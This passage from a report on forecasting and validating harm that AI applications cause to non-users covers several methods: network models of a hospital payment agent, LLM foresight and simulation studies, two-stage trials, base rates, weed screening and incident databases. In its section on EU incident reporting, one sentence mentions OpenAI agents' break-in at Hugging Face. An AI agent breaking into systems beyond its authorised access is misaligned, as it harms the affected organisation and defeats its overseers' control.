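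| Basis for the estimate | Hospitals | Suppliers that stop |
|---|---|---|
| Signed contracts | 60 | 94 |
| Forecast, 60% too high | 80 | 200 |
| Forecast, correct | 200 | 1,611 |
| Forecast, 60% too low | 320 | 3,344 |
| All customers of the accounting software | 600 | 4,939 |

The highest adoption figure in the forecast range is four times the lowest, but it results in almost 17 times as many stopped suppliers. The range also includes the contagion threshold, which is between 180 and 200 users, so a regulator can't tell from the forecast whether the failure would die out or keep spreading.

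A company with a large existing audience can move through such a range in weeks. Meta launched its Muse agent in September 2026. On 21 October its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half, CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*. The UK Treasury's six months would be far too slow for a product that grew that quickly and that other businesses came to depend on.

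Hospitals buy software more slowly than people open accounts, and they sign contracts before they start using it. That delay would let a regulator act on signed contracts instead of relying on the sales forecast. The regulator could require the vendor to report each contract when it is signed and to show, before the hundredth hospital goes live, that its customers can still pay by hand.

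## What can expert foresight, simulation and small trials add?

Contracts and customer lists show who will use an application, but not how outsiders will react when it fails. Before a full release, a vendor or regulator can consult experts about the likely consequences, simulate them, or observe what happens when a few customers use the application.

### Asking what happens next

The Futures Wheel is a brainstorming method for tracing indirect effects. Participants write a product in the middle of a page and ask, "If this occurs, then what happens next?" They ask the same question about each answer, usually for three rounds. For the hospital payment agent, a participant might write that suppliers go unpaid, then that they demand cash in advance from every hospital, and then that a hospital that never bought the agent runs short of cash.

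Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, had language models do this exercise and compared their answers with people's. The four uses of AI were a chatbot companion, a soft toy that answers children's science questions, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an app, then only a concept, that matches people who want to die with providers of assisted dying. Six copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini worked separately, each with its own attitude to AI, such as alarmed or enthusiastic. The researchers repeated the process 30 times for each use. The average number of consequences per run ranged from 86 for the toy to 110 for the griefbot. After the models removed benefits and duplicates, 27 risks remained for the toy and 47 for the griefbot.

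Forty-two experts and 42 laypeople then did the exercise individually, some with an AI assistant. For the three newer uses, the experts who worked without AI listed between 7 and 17 distinct risks per use, and the laypeople between 14 and 20. Another 290 experts rated the risks without knowing where they came from. For the toy, they judged the agents' risks to be systemic 86 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for the risks from people without AI help. The figures were 78 and 52 per cent for the griefbot, and 78 and 63 per cent for the assisted-dying app.

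Phrasing may explain part of this gap. The agents wrote about whole countries and markets ("Trust in mental health systems collapses nationally"), while people tended to write about individual lives. The agents' lists also weren't always more varied. Fröhling and colleagues sorted the risks into six categories, such as social, legal and economic, and calculated an index that is 0 if every risk is in one category and 1 if they are evenly spread. For the griefbot, the agents scored 0.71, the laypeople 0.24 and the experts 0.20. For the toy, the laypeople scored 0.50 and the agents 0.42. None of these lists included an environmental risk, though a specialist mentioned the waste from discarded toys in a later interview.

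According to the paper's abstract, the experts' risks were fewer but "judged more likely". The detailed comparison groups experts with laypeople, and the risks this combined group identified were not consistently rated more likely than the agents'. On a five-point likelihood scale, the agents' risks averaged 3.79 and the humans' 3.71 for the toy, and 3.79 and 3.81 for the assisted-dying app. The gap was largest for the griefbot, where the agents' risks averaged 3.71 and the humans' 3.12.

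Seven specialists also reviewed the agents' lists for the three newer uses. They rejected some risks as common to any AI product, and others because they could not see how the product would cause them. They added 19 risks of their own. One was that a child might tell only the toy about being abused, so no school or police officer would hear of it. Foresight like this is useful because it describes a route to harm that the manufacturer can check before selling any toys.

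All of these results concern what people and agents list and what other people find plausible, not what later happens. The number of different risks levelled off after about 20 runs, but that may only reflect the limits of what the model can generate. Fröhling and colleagues acknowledge that language models tend to recombine familiar concerns. A Futures Wheel could prompt the payment agent's vendor to ask suppliers about cash in advance, but the vendor could not learn from it how many late payers a supplier will tolerate.

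### A checklist with scores

The *Framework for Identifying Highly Consequential AI Use Cases*, published in 2023 by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, gives regulators a more formal method. It lists ten categories of harm, including physical injury and lost opportunities. The regulator rates each harm, on a scale that can run from 1 to 5, for four factors of severity (scale, scope, duration and whether some groups suffer disproportionately) and four of likelihood (probability, frequency, the difficulty of detecting the problem in time, and whether people can opt out). The regulator also rates benefits this way, and chooses the weights and the cut-off.

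The factor about opting out is relevant to spillover, since a supplier can't opt out of the software its customers use. But none of the eight factors covers whether harm to one party leads to harm to another. A regulator who averaged severity and likelihood could also give a frequent nuisance and a rare disaster the same score.

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether the scores match the harm that followed. The framework's text describes it as a starting point that regulators should adapt. According to Axios' *A new way to classify powerful AI* (2023), Stephanie Tolbert, who led the study at Johns Hopkins, hoped it would lead to a public registry of use cases. A registry that included scores from before each release would have made a test possible.

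### Simulated people and firms

In an agent-based model, a computer simulates many individuals who react to one another. Researchers used to write a rule for every decision, such as the one in the hospital example that a supplier stops delivering when three customers stop paying. They can now have a language model decide instead. A researcher might tell the language model that it is the finance manager of a linen supplier with enough cash for six weeks, list the hospitals that have not paid, and ask what it will do. The other simulated people see its response, perhaps an angry email or a cancelled delivery, in the next round.

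This could turn up reactions no modeller would have thought to write a rule for, but real people might not react the same way. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, tested this by using LLM agents to repeat a large experiment originally run with human volunteers. Each player was linked to several neighbours and chose in each round whether to cooperate with them or defect. Two cooperators earned 7 points each, and two defectors earned nothing. When a defector faced a cooperator, the defector earned 10 points and the cooperator nothing.

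The researchers tried nine language models, which cooperated at very different rates, and continued with a version of Llama 4 that came closest to the human average. Its match with that average is therefore partly due to how they chose it. But it also reproduced how cooperation fell early on and then levelled off. Cooperation was about the same on a second network, where some players had far more neighbours than others. The human players had shown the same result, although many theorists had expected more cooperation on that network.

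The individual agents were less lifelike. On the first network, cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points among the humans but only 7 among the agents. The agents also responded differently from the humans to what their neighbours had just done. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random improved some of the results but did not correct this difference.

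Too little variety in a simulation could badly distort its forecast of a cascade. Suppose a third of suppliers stop delivering when one customer stops paying, a third when three do and a third when five do, so that the average limit is still three. If the payment agent fails at 200 scattered hospitals and nobody pays by hand, 2,079 suppliers stop, compared with 1,611 if every supplier has a limit of three. With only 50 hospitals the figures are 688 and 58, so a simulation that gave every supplier the average limit would miss more than nine-tenths of the stoppages.

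Simulation results can also depend on details that should not matter. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had agents play ten rounds of a similar game with instructions to maximise their own payoff. The researchers presented these instructions as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table, without changing the meaning. With GPT-5.2, changing the format moved the rate of cooperation by as much as 76 percentage points. The same change moved another model's rate by 1 point. They ran each version 30 times, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

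Ye and colleagues conclude that researchers should vary such choices and report which results survive, applying the strictest checks to simulations that inform policy. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) examines whether interaction between agents amplifies or dampens small differences. Researchers can also check whether language models reproduce the results of older, rule-based simulations, as *SocioVerse2* (2026) does. This can expose a faulty simulation, but the older rules may themselves describe people poorly.

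In a simulation of the payment agent, some suppliers might phone the hospital, some might ask for cash and some might sell the debt to a bank. The vendor could then ask real suppliers about each possibility. It should not take the suppliers' limit from the simulation, because the forecast is very sensitive to that limit, as the earlier calculations showed.

### Trials that measure harm to non-users

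In an ordinary randomised trial, researchers treat some people, chosen at random, and compare them with the rest. The comparison is valid only if treating one person does not affect another, which statisticians call the assumption of no interference. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* explains that this assumption usually fails for infectious diseases, because one person's vaccination can protect others. *Network experiment designs for inferring causal effects under interference* describes the same problem in A/B tests, the trials that technology companies run on their users. Spillover is a kind of interference, so researchers who assume there is no interference will misjudge it.

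A two-stage trial gets round this by randomising twice. Researchers first divide the population into areas and draw at random the share of people to treat in each, including areas where they treat nobody. They then draw the individuals. Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran defined the effects that such a trial can measure in 2008, and *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* restates their definitions. Write *Y*(1, *s*) for the average outcome of treated people in areas where a share *s* receives treatment, and *Y*(0, *s*) for that of untreated people in the same areas. Then

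direct effect = *Y*(1, *s*) − *Y*(0, *s*)

indirect effect = *Y*(0, *s*) − *Y*(0, 0)

total effect = *Y*(1, *s*) − *Y*(0, 0).

The total effect is the sum of the other two. The indirect effect is the spillover onto people without the treatment.

In the hospital example, the "treatment" is having the payment agent when it fails everywhere. If 20 per cent of hospitals use it, a user loses an average of 28.2 of its 50 suppliers and a non-user loses 13.1. Users lose more because each of their suppliers is already missing at least one payer. If no hospital uses the agent, none loses any suppliers. The direct effect is therefore 15.1 suppliers, the indirect effect 13.1 and the total effect 28.2. An ordinary trial, which compares users with non-users, would measure only the direct effect, because the non-users would also have lost about a quarter of their suppliers.

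The design still requires that areas do not affect one another, an assumption known as partial interference. Villages can come close to meeting this assumption. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change* reports a trial in Honduras that first randomised the share of households in each village that would receive the intervention, and then randomised which households received it. But if people's contacts overlap, there may be no separate groups to randomise. *Methods for Assessing Spillover in Network-Based Studies of HIV/AIDS Prevention* raises this problem for people who use drugs. A drug wholesaler that serves every hospital in the country would cause the same problem in a trial of the payment agent. *Defining and Estimating Outcomes Directly Averted by a Vaccination Program* says that researchers rarely conduct two-stage trials.

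### Job-placement help in France

One of the best-known two-stage trials tested intensive job-search help that private agencies offered to unemployed French graduates under 30 from 2007. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) examined whether this help created jobs or only helped some people get jobs that others would have got. They sorted 235 local labour markets into groups of five similar ones, then randomly assigned the five markets in each group to offer help to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of eligible job seekers.

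The main results cover 11,806 people who were out of work at the start. Eight months later, those offered help were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job than people in the same areas who were not offered it (the direct effect). But those without an offer were 2.1 points less likely to have such a job than people in areas where nobody received help (the indirect effect). The total effect was therefore only about +0.4 points, which was not statistically significant. Researchers running an ordinary trial would have found only the 2.5-point gain and judged the programme a success.

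The loss was significant only at the 10 per cent level, and was not significant for the narrower outcome of a fixed-term contract of at least six months. The pattern was clearer for men than for women, which Crépon and colleagues had not expected and could not fully explain. They found larger losses in weak job markets, as their theory predicted. In the most competitive markets the loss was 7.7 points, according to a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials of social programmes.

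The trial also could not establish whether the loss grew as more people received help. One reason is that only about a third of those offered help took it up. Another is that eligible graduates made up just 19 per cent of young job seekers on average, so raising the share of graduates with an offer from 25 to 75 per cent raised the share of all young job seekers with an offer by only 9.5 percentage points. A trial of the payment agent could have the same problem if suppliers sold mostly to clinics and care homes, because the suppliers might then be under little strain even in a region where every hospital used the agent.

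The Freelancer.com study of cover letters found a similar kind of harm from an AI tool, since letters written without the tool also lost value. But the study followed an ordinary product launch, in which nobody had randomised the share of workers with access. A platform could randomise that share across lines of work, then compare workers without access in one line with those in another. This would work best if few people applied for jobs in more than one line.

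### Scaling up from 5 per cent

Suppose the vendor first releases the payment agent to 50 hospitals, or 5 per cent of the country's 1,000, scattered at random. The agent then fails at all of them for long enough that suppliers react, and nobody pays by hand. The chance that a supplier has three or more users among its 10 customers is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ − 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹ − 45 × 0.05² × 0.95⁸ = 0.0115,

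so about 1.2 per cent of suppliers stop delivering, or 58 of the 5,000. The vendor plans to have four times as many users. If it multiplies the damage by four, it will expect a failure to stop 4.6 per cent of suppliers, or 230. The network model puts the figure at 32 per cent, or 1,611, which is seven times as many.

A more sophisticated formula may not help. When adoption is very low, the chance of finding three users among a supplier's customers grows roughly with the cube of adoption. But multiplying 1.15 per cent by 4³ gives 74 per cent, more than twice the correct figure. The cube rule fails at higher adoption because many suppliers then have more than three users among their customers, and the extra users can't make a supplier stop a second time.

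The trial is much more useful if somebody records what happens to each supplier. In the failure at 50 hospitals, about 1,576 suppliers would have one customer that failed to pay, 373 would have two and 58 would have three or more. If all 58 in the last group stopped and no others did, the vendor would have discovered the limit of three and could put it into the network model to arrive at 32 per cent. Real suppliers would not behave so neatly, but the vendor could still see from the records how the chance of stopping rises with each extra customer that fails to pay.

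Even with good records, the vendor would learn nothing about the second round of damage from a failure at 5 per cent adoption. An average hospital without the agent would lose fewer than one of its 50 suppliers, and none would come near losing 20, the point at which a hospital in the earlier example stops paying its other suppliers. The vendor would still have to guess how hospitals behave when they are badly short of supplies, and its forecast of whether a failure at 20 per cent adoption dies out or spreads to everyone would depend on that guess.

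### Which routes a small trial can reveal

A small trial is best at revealing harm that the agent does directly, such as paying the wrong account, because each payment is a separate chance to observe it. If the agent pays 50 suppliers once a week for each of 50 hospitals, it makes 65,000 payments in 26 weeks. If none is wrong and errors are independent, the vendor can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 1 in 21,700. At 200 hospitals on the same schedule, the agent could still make 24 wrong payments a year.

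The agent may well not fail at all 50 hospitals at once during those 26 weeks, but the vendor can switch it off at all of them on purpose. A planned outage of a day or two would show how quickly staff go back to paying suppliers by hand, and would probably do little harm. An outage long enough to find out when suppliers stop delivering would be hard to justify, because the suppliers and patients have not agreed to take part.

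The trial's effect on other people's behaviour depends mainly on how concentrated its users are. If only 5 per cent of hospitals use the agent, suppliers have little reason to change their terms for everybody. The regulator could instead run the trial at 20 hospitals in a self-contained region of 100 hospitals and 500 suppliers. Those 20 would be only 2 per cent of the country's hospitals, but a failure at all of them would stop about 159 of the region's suppliers, the same 32 per cent as in the national example.

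Such a region could be informative even if the agent never failed. The regulator could see whether suppliers there began asking hospitals without the agent for cash in advance, and compare their terms with those in regions where no hospital had it. But a country of 1,000 hospitals has only ten regions of that size, and even the French trial, with 235 areas, could not show whether helping more job seekers did more harm to those who weren't helped.

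## What evidence would validate a spillover estimate?

A regulator that scores applications before release can check the scores a few years later against what happened. It first has to define what harm counts, who suffers it and by when. For the hospital payment agent, the outcome might be that a fault within three years of launch makes at least 50 suppliers stop delivering within 30 days. "Systemic harm" would be too vague, because a forecaster could count almost any serious harm as a correct prediction.

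The regulator also has to choose the applications before anyone knows how they turn out, which rules out famous cases such as the CrowdStrike outage. Someone has to record and date each prediction before release, because people who know an outcome tend to remember having expected it.

Spillover potential is the harm that would follow a failure, so an application that runs for three years without a failure does not test the estimate. Forecasters should therefore record both the chance of a failure and the harm to third parties if one happens. Together these give the chance that an application's harms will spread beyond its users within three years, which the regulator needs to decide whether to restrict a release.

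### Ranking, probabilities and the Brier score

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen application that cascaded had a higher score than a randomly chosen one that did not. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A test should also report calibration, because a good ranking can come with probabilities that are far too high or too low.

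The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, combines the two. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²,

where *p*ᵢ is the probability given to application *i*, and *o*ᵢ is 1 if it cascaded and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.2 adds 0.64 to the sum if the application cascades and 0.04 if it doesn't.

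A Brier score is easy to misread when the outcome is rare. Suppose harms spread beyond users in 10 of 1,000 applications. A forecaster who gives every application a 1 per cent chance gets a score of 0.0099, which looks excellent, but the forecasts do not distinguish between any of the applications. A new method is useful only if it scores below 0.0099.

### Nine right out of 306

Suppose 10 of 1,000 applications will cascade, and a test flags 90 per cent of those and clears 70 per cent of the rest. It flags nine of the 10 that will cascade and 297 of the 990 that will not. Of the 306 flagged applications, nine, or 2.9 per cent, will cascade.

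This is the base-rate problem. The test is right about most applications of either kind, yet almost every flag is a false alarm, because harmless applications are so much more common. The proportion of correct flags depends heavily on how common cascades are:

| Applications that cascade | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 2.9% |
| 10% | 25% |
| 50% | 75% |

A regulator might misread "catches 90 per cent" as meaning that a flagged application has a 90 per cent chance of cascading. If the regulator also gave cleared applications no chance of cascading, the Brier score would be 0.24, about 24 times as bad as the 0.0099 from having no test and forecasting 1 per cent every time. The correct probabilities, 2.9 per cent for flagged applications and 0.14 per cent for cleared ones, give a score of 0.0097, which improves on 0.0099 by less than 2 per cent.

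The test still has some value. Only one of the 694 cleared applications cascades, so a flagged application is about 20 times as likely to cascade as a cleared one. Whether that is good enough depends on what the regulator does with flagged applications.

### When a 3 per cent chance is enough to act

Suppose a precaution costs *C* and, if the application would have cascaded, avoids a loss of *L*. Without the precaution, the expected loss is *p* × *L*, where *p* is the chance of a cascade. The regulator should act when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, which means when

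*p* > *C* ÷ *L*.

If keeping staff who can make payments by hand costs €2 million and would avoid a loss of €100 million, the precaution is worth requiring when the probability of harm exceeds 2 per cent. Only the flagged applications exceed that threshold. Requiring the precaution for all 306 of them would cost €612 million and avoid €900 million of losses, even though 297 of those applications are harmless. Requiring it for all 1,000 applications would cost €2 billion and avoid €1 billion of losses.

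The test would not change the regulator's decision if the precaution were much cheaper or much more expensive. At €100,000, the threshold would be 0.1 per cent, and the regulator should require the precaution for every application, including those the test cleared. At €5 million, the threshold would be 5 per cent, and the regulator should not require it even for flagged applications. A test that caught the same nine cascades would justify requiring the €5 million precaution for flagged applications only if it raised at most 171 false alarms, instead of 297.

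A weak proxy may be good enough for deciding which vendors must submit a customer list, but much too weak for deciding which products to ban.

### Plants at the Australian border

Australia has used a test of this kind since 1997. According to the Australian Department of Agriculture, importers could previously bring in any plant not on a prohibited list. Now they can import a new species only if its score on the Weed Risk Assessment indicates that it is unlikely to become a weed. The questions cover the plant's history as a weed in other countries, its suitability to the Australian climate and its biology, such as how it reproduces. A plant that scores 0 or less may enter, one that scores 6 or more may not, and anything in between needs closer study.

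Pheloung, Williams and Halloy described the system in a 1999 paper. In the original test, experts scored 370 plants already in Australia as if they had not yet arrived. The system would have let in none of the 139 serious weeds and refused only 7 per cent of the 84 harmless plants. These results overstate the system's accuracy, because the designers chose the cut-offs after seeing how the same 370 plants scored, and the experts knew which plants had turned out to be weeds.

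Tests in other places are fairer, since nobody had fitted the cut-offs to the plants there. In *Consistent accuracy of the Australian weed risk assessment system across varied geographies*, Gordon, Onderdonk and colleagues (2008) averaged results from six such tests, including ones in New Zealand, Florida and the Czech Republic. The system correctly identified 90 per cent of major invaders and 70 per cent of non-invaders. But these tests also used plants whose behaviour was already known. *Lessons learned from testing the Australian weed risk assessment system* reports that the tests differed in the proportion of invaders and in how much evidence a scorer needed to answer a question.

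Few new plants become serious weeds. Pheloung's *Use of the weed risk assessment tool in Australia's approach* reports that people have deliberately brought about 30,000 species to Australia, and about 300 have become serious weeds. That is 1 per cent, the same as in the example of the 1,000 applications. Between 1997 and 2003 the government assessed close to 1,000 proposals and refused 30 per cent of them. If the 90 and 70 per cent figures held for these proposals, only about nine of the roughly 300 refused plants would have become serious weeds.

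In the original test, by contrast, 77 per cent of the plants were weeds of some sort. With that many weeds, the same accuracy would make 91 per cent of refusals correct. Caley, Lonsdale and Pheloung, in *Quantifying uncertainty in predictions of invasiveness*, corrected for this and found that the chance that a plant with a given score would become a weed depended heavily on the base rate. Nobody knows the base rate well. A 1999 review by Smith, Lonsdale and Fortune considered anything from 0.01 to 17 per cent possible, with 2 per cent most likely.

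Keller, Lodge and Finnoff (2007), in *Risk assessment for invasive species produces net bioeconomic benefits*, counted both the damage that weeds do and the value of the harmless plants that Australia turns away. They found that Australia's screening system has a net benefit under all reasonable assumptions, because people can rarely get rid of an invasive plant and its damage goes on for decades. Hulme (2012), in *Weed risk assessment*, disagreed. He judged that such systems are usually not accurate enough when base rates are low, even after allowing for costs and benefits, and preferred to spend the money on finding and controlling weeds early. He later joined Gordon and more than 20 other researchers in defending the assessments against another critique, in *Weed Risk Assessments Are an Effective Component of Invasion Risk Management*.

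The threshold formula explains much of this dispute. Even a 3 per cent chance that an ornamental shrub will become a serious weed can justify refusing it, because keeping out one shrub costs little and a serious weed costs a great deal for a very long time.

### Bats that carry coronaviruses

The weed system's accuracy figures are retrospective, but researchers looking for animals that carry dangerous viruses have tested predictions made in advance. In 2020, Becker, Albery and colleagues used eight statistical models to predict which bats carry betacoronaviruses, the group that includes the virus behind COVID-19 (*Optimising predictive models to prioritise viral discovery in zoonotic reservoirs*, 2022). They knew of 79 infected species, and the combined models flagged 371 of 1,037 others as likely hosts.

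Over more than a year, researchers found 47 more host species, some newly discovered and some missing from the original data. The combined models had flagged 36 of the 47, or 77 per cent. Since the models had flagged 36 per cent of all the candidates, a random list of the same length would have included about 17 of the 47.

A count of hits can mislead without that comparison. Three of the eight models flagged every new host among the species they could rank, but a model can do that by flagging nearly every species. Becker and colleagues therefore plotted the share of new hosts that each model flagged against the share of all species it flagged. Random guessing would give an area under this curve of about 0.5. Three models based on the bats' traits, such as their ecology and relationship to other species, scored between 0.73 and 0.79. Four models based on the network of known links between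 animals and viruses did no better than chance, scoring between 0.42 and 0.56. The combination of all eight scored 0.75.

The models built only on known links could not rank a species with no recorded viruses, and an application with no deployment history is in much the same position. Anyone who plans to rely on a model for cases with no recorded history should therefore test it on such cases first. This doesn't show that network models of suppliers would fail, because a hospital's ledger is far more complete than virologists' records of bats.

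Becker and colleagues could confirm that a bat was a host but could almost never prove that it was not, since an infection may be rare or brief. So they could not say how many of the 371 flags were wrong. Researchers also look for viruses where they expect to find them, so the 47 discoveries were not a random sample.

Some virologists think this kind of prediction is a poor use of money. Holmes, Rambaut and Andersen (2018), in *Pandemics*, argued that wide surveys of animal viruses would be "of little practical value" in stopping outbreaks (quoted in KFF's *Disease Outbreak Prevention Funding Should Go Toward Human Surveillance*). They wanted to monitor human populations closely instead, so that a new virus could be identified within days.

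Wille, Geoghegan and Holmes (2021), in *How accurately can we assess zoonotic risk?*, also objected to the data. In 2008, about 90 per cent of the known viruses of fish caused disease in their hosts. By 2020, researchers had found ten times as many fish viruses, and the proportion had fallen below 20 per cent because they had started to look at healthy fish. A model trained on the earlier records would have learned what scientists chose to study. Wille and colleagues fear that many risk scores mainly identify the best-studied animals.

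Surveillance can complement prediction, since field workers can use a list of likely hosts to choose which animals to sample. It can replace prediction only where there is time to respond. In the hospital example, somebody watching for late payments would notice a failed agent within days, probably before most suppliers lost patience. But the warning would help little if the hospitals had already dismissed the staff who could make payments by hand. The hospitals would need a forecast before the release to decide whether to keep those staff.

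### Why applications are harder to score than plants

A plant's record in other countries is often the most informative fact about it. In the original Australian test, the full score correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.69, and the part based on climate and history abroad correlated at 0.62 by itself. An AI application that launches everywhere on the same day has no record from other countries to assess.

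The other questions have some value. *An analysis of assessment outcomes from eight years' operation* (Weber, Panetta and colleagues, 2009) reproduced the system's decision for 65 per cent of species with just four characteristics: climate suitability, reproduction within a year, self-fertilisation, and tolerance of cutting, cultivation or fire. However, that result measures agreement with the score, not with how the plants later behaved.

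A plant also remains the same species after it enters the country, whereas a vendor can change an application's model or permissions overnight. A prediction about the first version may have little bearing on the version that fails, so forecasters would have to record which changes require a new prediction.

The shortage of cases also makes validation difficult. *Applying a weed risk assessment approach to GM crops* points out that only comparing predictions with outcomes can show whether a method is reliable, and that too few genetically modified plants have been assessed to make this easy. Few of the many AI applications are known to have cascaded. If 10 of 1,000 applications cascaded and a test caught nine of them, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 55 to almost 100 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

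### What incident records leave out

Any test of a spillover estimate needs a record of what happened. The AI Incident Database had collected more than 1,200 cases of harm or near misses by October 2025, according to Hoffmann. The OECD's monitor gathers cases from the news. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) combined these two collections with a third and obtained 9,705 news articles, but the three define harm and incidents differently.

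These collections do include people who never used the system, such as the defendants whom COMPAS scored, but they cover chains of failure much less well. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, recorded one main failure for each incident, so it could not measure longer chains. It also warns that databases may list related events separately, which could make a cascade look like several unconnected incidents. To follow the PocketOS case, a researcher would have to record three victims in order: the software company, the car-rental firm and the customer whose booking had disappeared.

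Shared components are also hard to trace. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) links 1,901 incidents to the companies that provided or deployed the AI system, but its main analysis leaves out the supplier of the underlying model. (Including those suppliers did not change its results, which concern what companies tell investors.) Often nobody outside the company knows which model a product uses, so two failures caused by the same faulty model may look independent.

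The worst gap is probably the cases that never reach a database. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six steps a case must pass through to get there: somebody must notice the harm, recognise AI as the cause, record it and report it, and the database must then pick up the report and judge that it fits. Suppose a dramatic failure has a 90 per cent chance of getting through each step and a slow, diffuse one has a 50 per cent chance. Then 53 per cent of the dramatic failures would reach the database, but only 1.6 per cent of the diffuse ones. A proxy tested against that database would seem to predict harm even if it predicted only newsworthiness.

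Compulsory reports could fill some of these gaps. *Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report incidents that "directly or indirectly" lead to serious harm, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The definition is not limited to harm to users, and "indirectly" could include harm that passes through several organisations. But the payment agent is not on the list of high-risk uses, so its vendor would not have to report incidents under this article. There are also unlikely to be enough reports to be useful before 2028, because the rules only start in December 2027.

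Under a separate duty, developers of the most capable models must already report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes the reporting template. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) quotes a draft of the EU's code of practice that calls for these developers to provide the chain of events and a root cause analysis, which a study of cascades would need. However, the reports go to the authorities, not the public, and may not cover every case. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argues that OpenAI had to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face but that similar incidents in future may not have to be reported.

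None of these sources lists the applications that did no harm. Without that list, a researcher can't work out a base rate or count false alarms.

### When a warning prevents the harm

Australia never found out whether the 300 or so plants it refused would have become weeds. Restricting flagged AI applications would likewise keep anyone from finding out whether their harms would have spread without the restrictions. The surcharge on designated banks creates the same problem.

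One remedy is to compare products just above and just below a cut-off. If the regulator restricts any product with at least 100 hospital customers, products with 95 and 105 should be much alike apart from the restriction. If the restriction lowers the chance of a cascade from 3 to 1 per cent, researchers would need more than 700 products on each side for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Vendors might also stop at 99 customers to avoid the restriction, much as banks shrink at the end of the year. The regulator could prevent that by choosing at random which products near the cut-off to restrict.

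Researchers can make a comparison for high-risk products as well if a restriction starts on different dates in different regions, ideally in random order. They can then compare the same application with and without the restriction. This works only if harm stays within a region. It also measures the restriction's effect, which is not quite the same as showing that the original estimate was right.

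Near misses are far more common than cascades. When the payment agent fails at 50 scattered hospitals, 58 suppliers stop delivering, but 1,949 others lose one or two payers. Researchers could ask those 1,949 suppliers whether they cut orders or borrowed money to get through the month. But calling these suppliers near misses assumes that the next missed payment would have mattered.

The regulator can also test each link of the chain separately. For the payment agent, it would ask whether a fault stops payments at every hospital, whether staff can pay by hand, how many non-paying hospitals a supplier will tolerate, and what hospitals do when supplies run short. It can answer most of these questions using planned outages and records of late payment. But small errors multiply when the links are combined. If the true value for each of four links could be 20 per cent above or below its estimate,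 the true product could be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.1 times the estimated one. Separate tests also cannot rule out that the links fail together, for example because a cyber attack stops the agent and locks staff out of the bank's website.

The regulator should test the links first, because it can do most of this testing before release. Comparing restricted and unrestricted products gives better evidence about the rules, but it takes years and many applications.

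### A study that could prove the proxies wrong

A workable study would measure how much harm follows each fault instead of waiting for rare catastrophes. Researchers could enrol 600 business applications before release, in sectors such as health care, payments and freight. The sample should include applications that run on powerful models but that few organisations rely on, and applications that run on simple models but that many organisations rely on. Otherwise capability and dependence would rise together, and researchers couldn't tell which one affected the amount of harm.

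Before each release, an independent body would store the predictions. It would record the model's training compute and test results, the expected number of users, a dependence score, a range from a network model, and a list of likely consequences written by experts. It would also record any restriction the regulator imposed.

The follow-up would last three years. Whenever an application failed at two or more customers for at least a day, assessors who had not seen the predictions would contact a random sample of the organisations that deal with those customers. They would ask what each organisation had lost and whether it had then failed to meet its obligations to anyone else. They would use the second answer to identify cascades, including those that newspapers never report.

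Suppose 240 of the applications had such a fault, and in 24 of them it harmed at least ten outside organisations. If a proxy then had an AUC of 0.75, its 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.63 to 0.87. This would show that the proxy predicts better than chance, but a sample this size probably wouldn't show which of two similar proxies is better.

The researchers should publish in advance what would count as failure:

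| Proxy | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Compute and capability tests | Among applications that fail, those on more capable models do no more harm to outsiders, even when the harm comes from something the application did and not from an outage |
| Reach | User numbers add nothing to the ranking once dependence is known |
| Dependence | Applications with few dependants, or with easy substitutes, cause large spillovers as often as the others |
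| Network model | The harm falls outside the model's 90 per cent range in far more than a tenth of cases, or the model ranks applications no better than dependence alone |
| Expert foresight | Most of the harm arrives by routes that were not on the experts' lists, or events they gave a 10 per cent chance happen 2 per cent of the time |

A null result would be weak evidence if very few faults caused serious harm. With only 10 such cases, the interval around an AUC of 0.75 would widen to 0.57–0.93, so the researchers should extend the follow-up before dropping any proxy.
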